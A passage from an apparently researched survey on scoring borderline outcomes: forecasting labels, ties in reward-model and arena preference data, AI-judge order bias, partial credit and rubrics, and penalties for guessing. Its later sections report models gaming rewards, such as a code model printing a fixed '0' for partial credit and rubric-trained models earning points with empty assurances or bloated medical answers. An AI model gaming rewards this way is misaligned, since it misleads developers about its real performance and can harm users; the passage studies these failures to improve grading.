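| *AlphaBet* | 1,028 Polymarket events | Brier | Drops 50–50 resolutions |
| Afifi and colleagues | 2,113 from Polymarket | Brier | No stated rule |

### What researchers have measured

None of these studies trained the same model on the same questions under different conventions, and no other published experiment appears to have done so. The four forecasts for the running example follow from the mathematics of the Brier score, and nobody has shown how closely a real model approaches them after limited training.

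The nearest controlled test is in Levy's 2026 thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*. Levy took grade-school math problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a probability. One version of the training used the answer itself as the label. Another used a weighted coin toss, so a problem whose answer was 30 had a 30% chance of being labeled 100 and was otherwise labeled 0. A third rewarded only the correct format. The coin-toss results were closer to the exact-label results in one run and to the format-only results in another.

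Exact labels and coin tosses have the same average, so the best forecast under a proper score is the same for both. The experiment therefore measures how much noisy labels slow learning, and doesn't test whether a convention shifts the forecasts. Noise may not be the only cause of the difference, because Levy describes GRPO with division by the standard deviation, which would push the forecast towards 0 on a coin-toss problem with an answer of 30.

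Levy also trained a small model on 512 open Polymarket questions, using the current price as a fractional label. Its forecasts were closer to market prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, which shows that it learned to imitate the market. Levy concludes that prices make better labels than outcomes, but the runs trained on outcomes used different questions and a different research tool. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes training on prices instead of outcomes as trading variance for bias. Prices are less noisy, but a model trained on them also learns the traders' mistakes and their guesses about how the resolver will rule.

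Chandak and colleagues came close to testing the effect of dropping unclear cases. A model trained on 10,000 fully filtered questions did better than one trained on 30,000 questions filtered only for leaked answers. However, the full filter also removed questions about past events, kept only the best question from each article and excluded numeric answers, so the improvement can't be attributed to clearer outcomes alone.

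### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could take a few thousand questions with clear outcomes and treat a random 20% as if they were borderline. They would then train four copies of one model, which would differ only in whether those questions were dropped or recorded as 0.5, No or Yes. They would train a fifth copy on the true outcomes. All five would use the same prompts and number of training steps, with extra clear questions replacing the dropped ones. Each version would need several runs, since Levy's two runs gave different results, and the training should not divide by the standard deviation.

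If the fifth copy forecasts q on a new question, the mathematics predicts the other four:

| Treatment of the chosen 20% | Predicted forecast | When q = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | q | 0.90 |
| Recorded as 0.5 | 0.8q + 0.10 | 0.82 |
| Recorded as No | 0.8q | 0.72 |
| Recorded as Yes | 0.8q + 0.20 | 0.92 |

The researchers could compare the forecasts directly, without waiting for the new questions to resolve. Direct comparison is useful because the effect on scores can be small. If 8% of outcomes were borderline, midpoint coding would move a 0.90 forecast only to 0.87 and worsen the Brier score on the clear questions by about 0.001. That difference would be twice its standard error only with about 1,400 clear questions.

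A second stage would retrain the four versions using outcomes that really were borderline, as identified by experts who had not seen the official resolutions. This would show whether a model learns which questions are likely to end unclearly, which random relabeling can't test. Scoring every version under all four conventions would also show how much worse a model scores when it is trained under one convention and graded under another.

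## Ties between two answers in reward-model data

A forecasting question usually has an outcome that someone can check, but when an annotator compares two answers from a language model, the verdict itself is the outcome. The right verdict may be that neither answer is better, which the formula used in most reward models does not allow.

### From verdicts to rewards

The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking items from paired comparisons, gives each answer a number, its reward. The chance that an annotator prefers A to B depends only on the gap between the two rewards, d = r_A − r_B:

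P(A preferred) = σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

The gap is the logarithm of the odds that an annotator prefers A, so a gap of 0 means a 50% chance of preferring A, a gap of 1.10 means 75% and a gap of 1.79 means 86%.

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score, r. For each pair of answers in the training data, its penalty is −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). This is the logarithmic score again, so a reward model in effect forecasts which answer annotators will choose.

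Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out assumptions that lead to this formula. Each answer has a fixed true value. Each annotator adds a personal bias to that value and always picks the answer with the higher total. If the differences between biases follow a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, the result is Bradley–Terry. On this reading, 75% means that three quarters of annotators would choose A, not that each annotator is 75% sure. The model has no exact ties because the two totals are never equal.

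An answer in reward-model data also typically appears in only one comparison, so the network has to estimate its reward from verdicts on similar answers. Sun and colleagues contrast this with a public ranking of 130 chatbots, where each chatbot took part in more than 26,000 comparisons on average.

### What annotators can report

The simplest format is a forced choice, in which annotators have to pick one answer even if they see no difference between the two. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset uses this format and has more than 160,000 pairs and no ties. In one pair, a user wants help with an outdoor running routine. The assistant asks what kind of running interests the user in one answer, and what kind of program the user is looking for in the other.

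Other datasets offer a tie button, and some also ask how much better the preferred answer is. For Llama 2 (2023), Meta's annotators chose among "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better". According to *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), Meta subtracted a margin of 3, 2, 1 or 0 from the gap between the two answers' scores before calculating the penalty, so the model had to separate the answers more widely when the annotator saw a big difference. "Negligibly better" had a margin of 0, which made it an ordinary forced choice.

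NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 data records preferences between two answers on a scale from −3 to +3. According to *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), three to five annotators rated each pair, and NVIDIA averaged the three most similar ratings and rounded the result. If two annotators slightly prefer A (+1) and one slightly prefers B (−1), the average of 0.33 rounds to 0, a tie that no annotator reported.

Developers often collect detailed grades and then discard them. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that Meta again used four grades for Llama 3, but treated the top two as the same and dropped comparisons given the lower two.

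All of these formats were still in use in 2025 and 2026. Afsharrad and colleagues trained on HelpSteer3, which kept the seven-step scale. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on plain pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a study of video generation, trained a reward model on wins, losses and ties.

### Three ways to train on a tie

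Developers can drop a tie, which is a form of annulment and has the same selection effect. They can instead use midpoint coding, which counts the tie as half a win for each answer. The penalty for a tied pair is then −½ ln σ(d) − ½ ln σ(−d), where d is the gap between the two answers' scores, and it is smallest when d is zero.

The third option is an added category, with a formula that gives ties their own probability. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, explain the two standard versions. Rao and Kupper reasoned in 1967 that judges can't perceive very small differences. In their model, a judge reports a winner only if the perceived gap exceeds a threshold α:

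P(A preferred) = σ(d − α), P(B preferred) = σ(−d − α), and the rest are ties.

Davidson proposed a different formula in 1970. It keeps the ratio of wins for A to wins for B at e^d however common ties are, and makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning chances. The three probabilities then stand in the ratio

P(A preferred) : P(tie) : P(B preferred) = e^(d/2) : c : e^(−d/2),

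where a larger c means more ties. In both models, ties become rarer as the gap grows.

Suppose that 60% of annotators prefer A, 30% report a tie and 10% prefer B.

| Treatment of ties | Calculation | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | ln(0.60/0.10) | 1.79 |
| Half a win each | ln(0.75/0.25) | 1.10 |
| Davidson | ln(0.60/0.10) | 1.79 |
| Rao–Kupper | ½ [ln(0.60/0.40) + ln(0.90/0.10)] | 1.30 |

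If ties are dropped, A has six verdicts for every one for B. Counting each tie as half a win for each answer adds 15 percentage points to both sides, which lowers the odds to three to one. In Davidson's model, the gap between A and B also comes from the six-to-one ratio, because a separate parameter, c, accounts for the ties. Here c is 1.22.

The Rao–Kupper gap is the average of the two gaps found by counting every tie for one answer or the other. Counting every tie for B gives odds of 0.60 to 0.40 and a gap of 0.41, and counting every tie for A gives odds of 0.90 to 0.10 and a gap of 2.20. The fitted threshold is 0.90.

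Davidson and dropping ties give the same gap only when c is fitted to this one pair. A reward model normally uses the same c or α for every pair. Chen and colleagues chose c = 2 and α = 1.10 so that equally good answers tie half the time. With those values, the same verdicts give a gap of 2.20 under Davidson and 1.45 under Rao–Kupper. Davidson's gap rises because the model predicts 41% ties at a gap of 1.79 when c = 2. The annotators reported only 30%, and a larger gap brings the prediction closer to that.

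All four treatments rank A above B. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to get the order right, which is true when a developer uses it to pick the best of several answers. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gap, d. Developers usually penalize a model for moving away from its starting version, and if that penalty has weight β, the ideal trained model multiplies its original odds of producing A instead of B by e^(d/β). With β = 1, a gap of 1.79 multiplies them by six and a gap of 1.10 by three. If the gaps under two treatments differed by the same factor on every prompt, a developer could compensate by changing β. But some kinds of prompt produce far more ties than others, so no single β would correct for the difference.

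### Experiments with tied pairs

In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) calculated how a forced choice changes the gap. They assume that annotators follow the Rao–Kupper model but pick one of two equal answers at random when there is no tie button. On average, this gives each answer half a win, so in the example a Bradley–Terry model would learn a gap of 1.10 instead of 1.30. The shrinkage depends on θ, which is e^α. At θ = 5, the value they used in their larger experiments, small gaps shrink by 44%. This is a bias only if the Rao–Kupper gap is the right thing to measure. A developer who only wants to know how a forced vote would split gets the correct answer, 75%, from the smaller gap.

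They then added a correction for the shrinkage when training on HH-RLHF. With it, a 160-million-parameter model's accuracy at identifying the preferred answer rose from 53% to 60%. A corrected 2.8-billion-parameter model won 56% of decided comparisons against the uncorrected one with Llama 3 as the judge, and 54% with Qwen2.

Both experiments used data without ties. For a third, Liu, Ge and Zhu couldn't find enough pairs that people had labeled as ties, so they used the same two language models to identify HH-RLHF pairs with equally good answers. Llama 3 labeled 847 pairs as ties and Qwen2 labeled 3,553, about 0.5% and 2% of the dataset. The researchers then trained models on mixtures with different shares of these ties. The model with a tie category beat the ordinary one more often as the share of ties increased, and its lead was largest when every pair was a tie.

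That last result is weaker than it looks. The training method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. An answer's reward is β times the logarithm of how much more likely the model has become to produce it, so the gap between any two answers' rewards starts at zero. The target gap for a tie is also zero, so a model trained only on ties should not change at all. That model probably won because the other one was trained on forced choices between nearly equal answers.

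*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* tested half-wins, again with simulated verdicts. A reward model with 27 billion parameters supplied the probability that answer A was better, and the researchers converted this into labels with two, three or five levels. They then trained two smaller models on the labels. On a separate benchmark, the Llama model's accuracy was 76.7% with yes-or-no labels, 80.2% when 0.5 was also allowed, and 81.0% with five levels. The Gemma model's accuracy rose from 82.4% with yes-or-no labels to 85.8% with either three or five levels. This fits the paper's theory that finer labels are less noisy.

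A second test kept the number of training pairs at 32,768 and changed the share of ties.

| Share of ties | Llama, similar data | Llama, separate benchmark | Gemma, similar data | Gemma, separate benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2% | 76.6% | 93.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 93.4% | 76.7% | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 93.4% | 75.5% | 95.3% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 92.7% | 77.5% | 95.2% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 34.3% | 44.2% | 48.1% | 49.3% |

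Including some ties in training improved performance slightly on data like the training set, but results on the separate benchmark showed no clear pattern. Calibration improved more. When a quarter of the pairs were ties, the Llama model's logarithmic score against the 27-billion-parameter model's probabilities improved from 1.04 to 0.33, and the Gemma model's from 6.48 to 0.60. A score of 6.48 is far worse than the 0.69 that a model would get by always answering 50%, so the Gemma model trained without ties must have been extremely overconfident. Training on ties alone failed, because a model can satisfy every tie by giving all answers the same reward.

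*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* also argues against the Rao–Kupper model because it needs an extra setting, covers only three verdicts, and predicts ties, which a football forecaster needs to do but a reward model doesn't. Afsharrad and colleagues have since removed the three-verdict limit. Their model divides the range of possible gaps between two answers' scores into bands, one for each grade, with "about equal" in the middle, and learns the boundaries from the data. With three verdicts and symmetric boundaries, it is the same as the Rao–Kupper model. The symmetric version had the best average score in 7 of 12 combinations of training data, base model and benchmark. On 448 held-out pairs, it predicted the exact grade 30% of the time and came within one grade 73% of the time.

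When it preferred the wrong answer, the average gap was also smaller, at 0.50 compared with 3.83 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Part of this difference may come from a penalty on large boundaries, which probably shrinks all of the model's rewards.

#### Ties in direct preference optimization

Chen and colleagues created their own tied pairs for machine translation. They generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality measure. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. In their first test, they trained a model with ordinary DPO on both kinds of pair, labeling the translation with the slightly higher score in each tied pair as the winner. This model translated worse than one trained on clear pairs alone.

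Using the Rao–Kupper or Davidson formula for the tied pairs removed the damage. The models then translated about as well as those trained only on clear pairs, and they stayed closer to the starting model. Summarization gave similar results. Staying close is useful to a developer who wants to limit side effects, but adding the ties did not improve the translations or summaries.

Training on ties did make the models much better at recognizing other ties. On new sentences, a model trained only on clear pairs correctly classified 87% of clear pairs but just 33% of tied ones under the Rao–Kupper rule. Training with ties and the Rao–Kupper formula changed these figures to 75% and 72%. For the model trained only on clear pairs, reward gaps on tied pairs averaged 0.7 but had a standard deviation of 13.2, so it strongly preferred one translation almost every time.

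*SoliReward* (2025), a paper on video generation, warns that a reward model trained only on wins and losses learns to push rewards apart, and that the video model can then exploit the resulting spikes in reward without making better videos. The same danger is plausible for text, since a language model trained on arbitrary preferences would favor one good answer over another for no reason.

The most direct comparison of dropping ties with counting them as half-wins comes from outside language modeling. *RENEW* (2026) trained models to predict what happens next in simple puzzle games, using preferences between pairs of predictions. A tie was a pair with exactly the same error. Across three games and two training methods, neither treatment was consistently better, and most differences were within the margin of error. Because these ties were exact, they provide no evidence about how people use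 a tie button.

*EditReward* (2025), a paper on image editing, includes a tied pair in the training data twice if one image follows the instructions better and the other looks better. Each image is labeled the winner once. For a model with a single overall score, this is the same as giving each image half a win and doubling the pair's weight. The duplication can add information only if the model scores the two qualities separately.

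#### Testing reward models on equally good answers

RewardBench 2, a set of 1,865 test cases for reward models, includes 102 prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. A model that scores "red" at 5, "green" at 1 and "brown" at 0 meets only the first condition.

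In Malik and colleagues' 2025 results, the model with the best overall score (84.1) scored 81.2 on these prompts, while another model with a lower overall score (80.5) scored 90.6. A model can therefore be good at picking the best answer and still exaggerate differences between equally good ones. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) used the benchmark but left out these 102 prompts because they did not fit its test format.

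### Draws in arena rankings

On arena sites, users put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer or declare a draw. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied three datasets from Chatbot Arena with 106,000, 24,000 and 30,000 votes. Between 30% and 40% of the votes in each were draws.

Chatbot Arena's running Bradley–Terry ratings treated a draw as one win and one loss for each model, which pulls the two ratings together. Elo ratings, which come from chess, do much the same. A model rated 100 points above its opponent is expected to score 0.64 on average, so a draw, which scores 0.5, lowers its rating. This makes sense in chess, where a draw against a weaker player is a disappointing result, but two models in an arena may draw only because the user asked something that any chatbot could answer.

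Tang and colleagues tested this by leaving draws out of the rating updates and then predicting each new vote, including the draws. Accuracy improved by a relative 3.0% for Elo and 1.1% for Bradley–Terry. The absolute gains were small. On one dataset, Bradley–Terry's accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Removing the same number of votes at random did not help, so the improvement came from ignoring draws.

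GPT-4.1 also rated the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 questions. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The difference between the two competing models' ratings barely predicted a draw unless it was among the largest 10%, where draws were only 4% to 11% less likely. These results fit poorly with Rao–Kupper and Davidson as models of arena votes, since both assume that draws are common when two competitors are close in strength. The formulas may suit reward models better, because a reward model scores the two answers themselves, and those scores can be close when the question is easy.

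### Equal answers and divided annotators

Suppose four annotators compare two answers, A and B. The average label is 0.5 if all four call them equal, but also if two strongly prefer A and two strongly prefer B. A Bradley–Terry model will learn a reward gap of zero in both cases.

Zero correctly forecasts an even split in a forced vote, both when the two answers are equally good and when people are divided over them. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* defines its labels as forecasts of this kind, and suggests telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the answer. But a developer should not want a chatbot to behave the same way in both cases. The chatbot can give either answer if they are equally good, but if people are divided, each answer will disappoint half of the users, and it might do better to ask what they want.

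In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how often annotators disagree, using individual verdicts from two datasets. One was HelpSteer2, including pairs that NVIDIA had left out of its public release because annotators disagreed too much. The other was MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair and a tie option. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, unless every verdict was a tie or a slight preference. By this definition, 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs diverged. In 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs and 11% of all MultiPref pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

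Most of these disagreements were not mistakes. Zhang and colleagues examined samples by hand and found that answer length contributed to 38% of disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Unclear requests contributed to about a fifth in each dataset. For example, when a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one answer described itself as a robust database and the other displayed a command prompt. Factual errors and broken outputs contributed to 14% of disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

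Zhang and colleagues tried to detect pairs that divided annotators by looking for small gaps between the two answers' rewards, but this did not work with ordinary reward models. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5, Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, even when trained on every annotator's verdict instead of the majority's. On MultiPref pairs that most annotators had called a tie, a model trained on majority verdicts still gave the higher-scoring answer a 66% chance of winning on average, compared with 79% where annotators agreed on a winner.

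Adding a tie category does not solve this problem. The Rao–Kupper and Davidson formulas predict the same share of ties for every pair of answers with equal scores, so they can't fit both a pair that always ties and one that never does.

Zhang and colleagues instead had the model predict a bell curve for each reward, with an average and a spread, so the difference between two rewards also has a spread. A difference from −0.5 to 0.5 counts as a tie, and one beyond 1.5 in either direction counts as a significant preference. If the average difference is zero and the standard deviation is 0.3, about 90% of annotators should report a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, only 20% should, and 45% should significantly prefer one answer or the other. This model scored 0.62 at detecting divided pairs in MultiPref and 0.58 in HelpSteer2, and was as accurate as ordinary reward models at predicting which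 answer people preferred. Those detection scores are better than chance but too low to find most divided pairs without many false alarms.

### AI judges and the order of the answers

Developers often use a language model instead of a person as the judge. Zhang and colleagues found that a widely used judging prompt produced a winner on 74% of MultiPref's diverging pairs, about the same as the 73% on pairs where people agreed. It also produced a winner on 43% of the pairs that most people had called a tie.

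Such verdicts can penalize a chatbot whose policy on refusing requests is reasonable. Zhang and colleagues identified the 50 most divisive prompts in a benchmark called WildBench. On 21 of them, people disagreed over whether a chatbot should comply or refuse, and in all 21 cases the benchmark's AI judge preferred the answer that complied.

AI judges also often change their verdict when the same two answers are presented in the opposite order, which can look like a tie. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three models on 1,120 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25% of the pairs, a small Qwen model on 44% and Llama 3 8B on 76%. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges that had to name a winner chose the same position in both orders, and so picked different answers, on 24% to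 53% of pairs.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual advice to run each comparison in both orders and record an inconsistent result as a tie. This stops the order from deciding the winner, but it mixes unreliable verdicts with real ties and makes the later treatment of ties more important. Suppose a judge picks A 90% of the time when A comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second, and the two verdicts are independent. A then wins both times in 45% of cases, B wins both times in 5%, and the other 50% are recorded as ties. Dropping those ties gives a log-odds gap of ln 9, or 2.20. Counting them as half a win each gives odds of 0.70 to 0.30 and a gap of 0.85, the same as single comparisons in random order would give. Dropping the ties therefore means training on a gap more than twice as large.

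Keeping the verdicts from both orders avoids the confusion. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) scores each verdict from +2, if the answer shown first is much better, to −2, if the answer shown second is much better. Half the difference between the two scores measures the preference for an answer, and half their sum measures the preference for a position. A judge that says "equal" twice gets 0 on both measures, while one that slightly prefers whichever answer comes first gets 0 for the answer and 1 for the position, so a developer can tell the two judges apart. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* keeps separate counts of full reversals, pairs that tie in only one order and pairs that tie in both.

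Judges can usually recognize a tie when the answers are identical. In *The Format is the Filter*, DeepSeek's model called a tie in 95.8% of 4,000 such comparisons. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), the judges tested with identical plain answers always called a tie, and the order of the answers affected the verdict only when one answer included what looked like citations. These tests don't show whether a judge can recognize when two different answers are equally good, which reward-model data requires.

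The scoring format can also create ties. *IdeaReward* (2026) compared models that rate research ideas one at a time. Language models restricted to whole-number ratings often gave both ideas in a pair the same score, in many cases on more than 40% to 60% of pairs. The paper's own reward models, which output decimals, did so on about 1% or fewer. The whole-number ties may be due only to rounding, but decimal scores rank one idea higher even when the difference is too small to be meaningful.

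## Partial credit for a single answer

Many AI benchmarks and training rewards score one answer at a time instead of comparing two. The outcome is borderline when an answer is partly right, the model declines to answer, or qualified raters disagree about the score.

### Half-right answers

Coding benchmarks usually run a program against a set of tests. The grader can either give credit only for passing every test or record the fraction passed. If a program has a 0.9 probability of passing each of ten tests, independently of the others, it passes 90% of them on average but passes all ten only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The gap disappears if the tests always pass or fail together.

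*RefineRL* (2026) compares all-or-nothing marking with two rules that stop counting at the first failed test. One records the fraction passed up to that point and the other squares it, which gives the later tests more weight. For the same program, the expected rewards are:

| Rule | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| All tests or nothing | 0.35 |
| Fraction passed before the first failure, squared | 0.49 |
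| Fraction passed before the first failure | 0.59 |
| Fraction of all tests passed | 0.90 |

The marking rule can also change which program a model should write. A program that always passes exactly eight of the ten tests earns 0.80 under fractional marking and 0 under all-or-nothing marking. A program that passes all ten 70% of the time and none otherwise averages 0.70 under both. Fractional marking therefore favors the first program, even though it never fully works, while all-or-nothing marking favors the second.

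#### Training on the fraction of tests passed

Developers use fractional rewards in training because all-or-nothing rewards often give a model nothing to learn from. GRPO compares several attempts at the same problem, so it gets no signal when they all fail. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 85% of groups of 16 attempts will contain no success.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, trained three models with fractional credit and again with all-or-nothing marking, keeping all other settings the same. In one setup, fractional credit sped up early learning, but the advantage faded, and the model ended up solving 40.9% of test problems on a single attempt, compared with 40.6% under all-or-nothing marking. Another model did worse with fractional credit, solving 44.2% compared with 46.4%. When the models had 16 attempts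 at each problem, all-or-nothing marking was ahead in all four comparisons, by about two percentage points.

This is probably because the number of tests passed is a poor guide to how close a program is to working. One problem was to compute, for each position in a grid, the product of all the other numbers. A program that multiplied everything into one enormous number and then divided passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time. Another program needed only a small repair but passed fewer tests.

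To see how common this was, Li and colleagues took 392 problems on which every attempt had failed at least one test, and used a language model to sort the attempts into fixable programs and wrong approaches. Both kinds appeared on 318 problems. On 36.5% of those, the best-scoring wrong approach passed more tests than the best-scoring fixable program.

#### Collecting credit without solving the task

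*Agnostics* (2025) describes a model that learned to exploit partial credit. The researchers trained it to write Lua programs, with a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0.2 for a program that ran without crashing but gave a wrong answer. The model began to submit "draft" programs that printed a fixed string such as "0" regardless of the problem. In two runs, it solved 13% and 16% of held-out problems, compared with 25% for a model trained without partial credit.

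Printing "0" was a sensible response to the reward. If a real attempt has probability s of passing every test and probability x of crashing, it earns s + 0.2(1 − s − x) on average, while printing "0" always earns 0.2. The real attempt earns more on average only if x is less than 4s, so a model that solves 5% of problems and crashes on 30% would earn more by printing "0".

*SecureCodeRL* (2026) uses a more generous scale, which gives 0.2 for valid code, 0.4 if it also runs without crashing and 0.6 if it also prints anything. The remaining 0.4 depends on the tests. The aim was to teach a model that often crashed or printed nothing. But if we ignore credit for individual tests, a real attempt scores higher on average than printing "0" only when it succeeds more often than it crashes.

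#### Rubrics

Developers often use a rubric, a checklist of weighted criteria, to grade medical advice and other answers that no program can test. A language model judges whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is usually the weighted share of the criteria that the answer meets.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that this kind of sum can make medical answers worse. Training raised a small model's score on a standard medical rubric from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physicians' separate criteria for whether the answer gets the main decision right fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

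Even before training, the reward favored naming more medical items over keeping the most important advice. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to name an extra item without discussing it, the reward rose by 7.3 points. When they deleted the most important advice, it fell by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless rewording changed it. A model could therefore make up for omitting an emergency referral by naming extra items.

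Grouping the same criteria and awarding a group's points only to answers that met every criterion in it recovered about a third of the loss. The paper's full method, which also cancels a group's points for specified failures such as delaying urgent care, reached 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, still well below the untrained model. An AI judge, not clinicians, did the scoring. The harm also depended on the subject, as two AI judges working without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model in writing tasks.

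Using a few groups is a compromise, because making the whole rubric all-or-nothing would bring back the problem of missing signals. An answer that meets each of 30 criteria with probability 0.9 would earn the reward only 4% of the time.

The outcome on a single criterion can also be borderline. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared the judge used in training with a panel of three stronger models, looking at criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met. With a weak judge, the share of these that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during medical training. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. In 36% of all wrongly credited cases, the criterion asked for several things and the answer supplied only some of them. The judge could mark a criterion only as met or not met, and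 it marked these as met.

Models can earn these points with very little content. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls it "vacuous credit" when judges give high marks to empty assurances and generic safety advice. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model increasingly wrote that its answer satisfied the rubric while leaving out the requested derivation. At one stage, all eight of its answers received full marks on 41% of prompts, so the rubric could no longer distinguish between them on those prompts. The paper's revised judge must quote the text that earns each content point, which makes empty claims easier to catch.

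### Declined answers

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0, and "I don't know" scores c. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score is p if it answers and c if it declines, so answering is better whenever p is greater than c. Most benchmarks set c to 0, which favors guessing even when the chance of being right is one in a thousand.

A grader can instead give nothing for declining and subtract a penalty k for a wrong answer. Answering then pays if p − (1 − p)k is positive. To make it pay only above a confidence of t, the penalty should be

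k = t/(1 − t).

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a confidence threshold t of 50%, 3 at 75% and 9 at 90%. Giving credit c for declining to answer has the same effect as setting t = c, because the two scoring scales differ only by an added constant and a positive multiplier.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 out of 100 questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it answers every question, it should get 70 right and 30 wrong.

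| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed | Score if it guesses | Score if it declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 70 | 60 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 62.5 | 60 |
| 1 | 50% | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | 75% | −20 | 60 |

#### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this kind of grading helps explain why models confidently state falsehoods. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

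Their explanation has two parts. The first concerns pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it has hardly seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

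Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but the second part of the argument is that developers tune models to do well on benchmarks, and most benchmarks reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench. The tenth, WildBench, could give some, but on its scale an honest "I don't know" might score below a fair answer containing falsehoods.

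One proposal is to add penalties for wrong answers to existing benchmarks and state the confidence threshold for answering in each question's instructions. When the threshold is stated, the same model can be best at every setting, since it can answer more often when the penalty is small. If the threshold is hidden, the model has to guess the grader's convention, as forecasters do when a question's rules are unclear.

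#### Objections

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that a language model only computes the next word and doesn't choose between answering and declining, so incentives can change its style but can't be the root cause of false statements. This is a good reason not to treat the model as a student who decides to bluff. But training can also make the words "I don't know" more or less likely. Chandak and colleagues, for example, made their forecasting model answer "Unknown" far less often by changing its reward. The pretraining argument doesn't require the model to choose anything either.

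A better objection is that the theory doesn't show how much of the problem comes from grading. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues attribute the problem to both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing, but don't separate the two experimentally. If missing knowledge matters most, changing how benchmarks score answers would help less than they hope.

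They acknowledge that their three categories also leave out half-right answers. A biography with one false statement counts as an error, just like one that is entirely invented. A model that is 90% sure of each of ten independent facts has a 35% chance of writing an error-free biography, so under a 50% threshold it should decline to write one. A more useful response would leave out the doubtful facts or mark them as uncertain.

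The right penalty also depends on the task. Kalai and colleagues want to add thresholds to SWE-bench, in which models fix software bugs. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, supports penalties on factual questions but notes that in coding it is useful to make attempts that might fail. A failed program often does little harm because tests can catch it, whereas a reader may never check an invented date.

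#### Benchmarks that penalize wrong answers

The company's own benchmark of factual knowledge, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), penalizes wrong answers but not declined ones. In the current version, the net score runs from −100 to 100, and equal numbers of right and wrong answers give 0. The penalty for a wrong answer is therefore 1, equal to the credit for a right one, so to maximize its score a model should answer only if it is more than 50% confident. At the benchmark's launch, all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one.

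Artificial Analysis also reports accuracy and a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that probably declines most questions, has the next lowest rate, 8%. The rate is misleading by itself, because a model that declined everything would have a hallucination rate of 0% and a net score of 0.

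These measures also affect the company's overall ranking of models. According to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*, accuracy on this benchmark makes up 10% of version 5.0 of the index, and the non-hallucination rate makes up 5%. The model in the example above would earn 11 of those 15 points by declining the 40 questions it doesn't know (6 for accuracy and 5 for avoiding false answers), but only 7 by guessing on all of them. This part of the index therefore gives developers a reason to train models to decline questions they can't answer.

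### Items with more than one defensible mark

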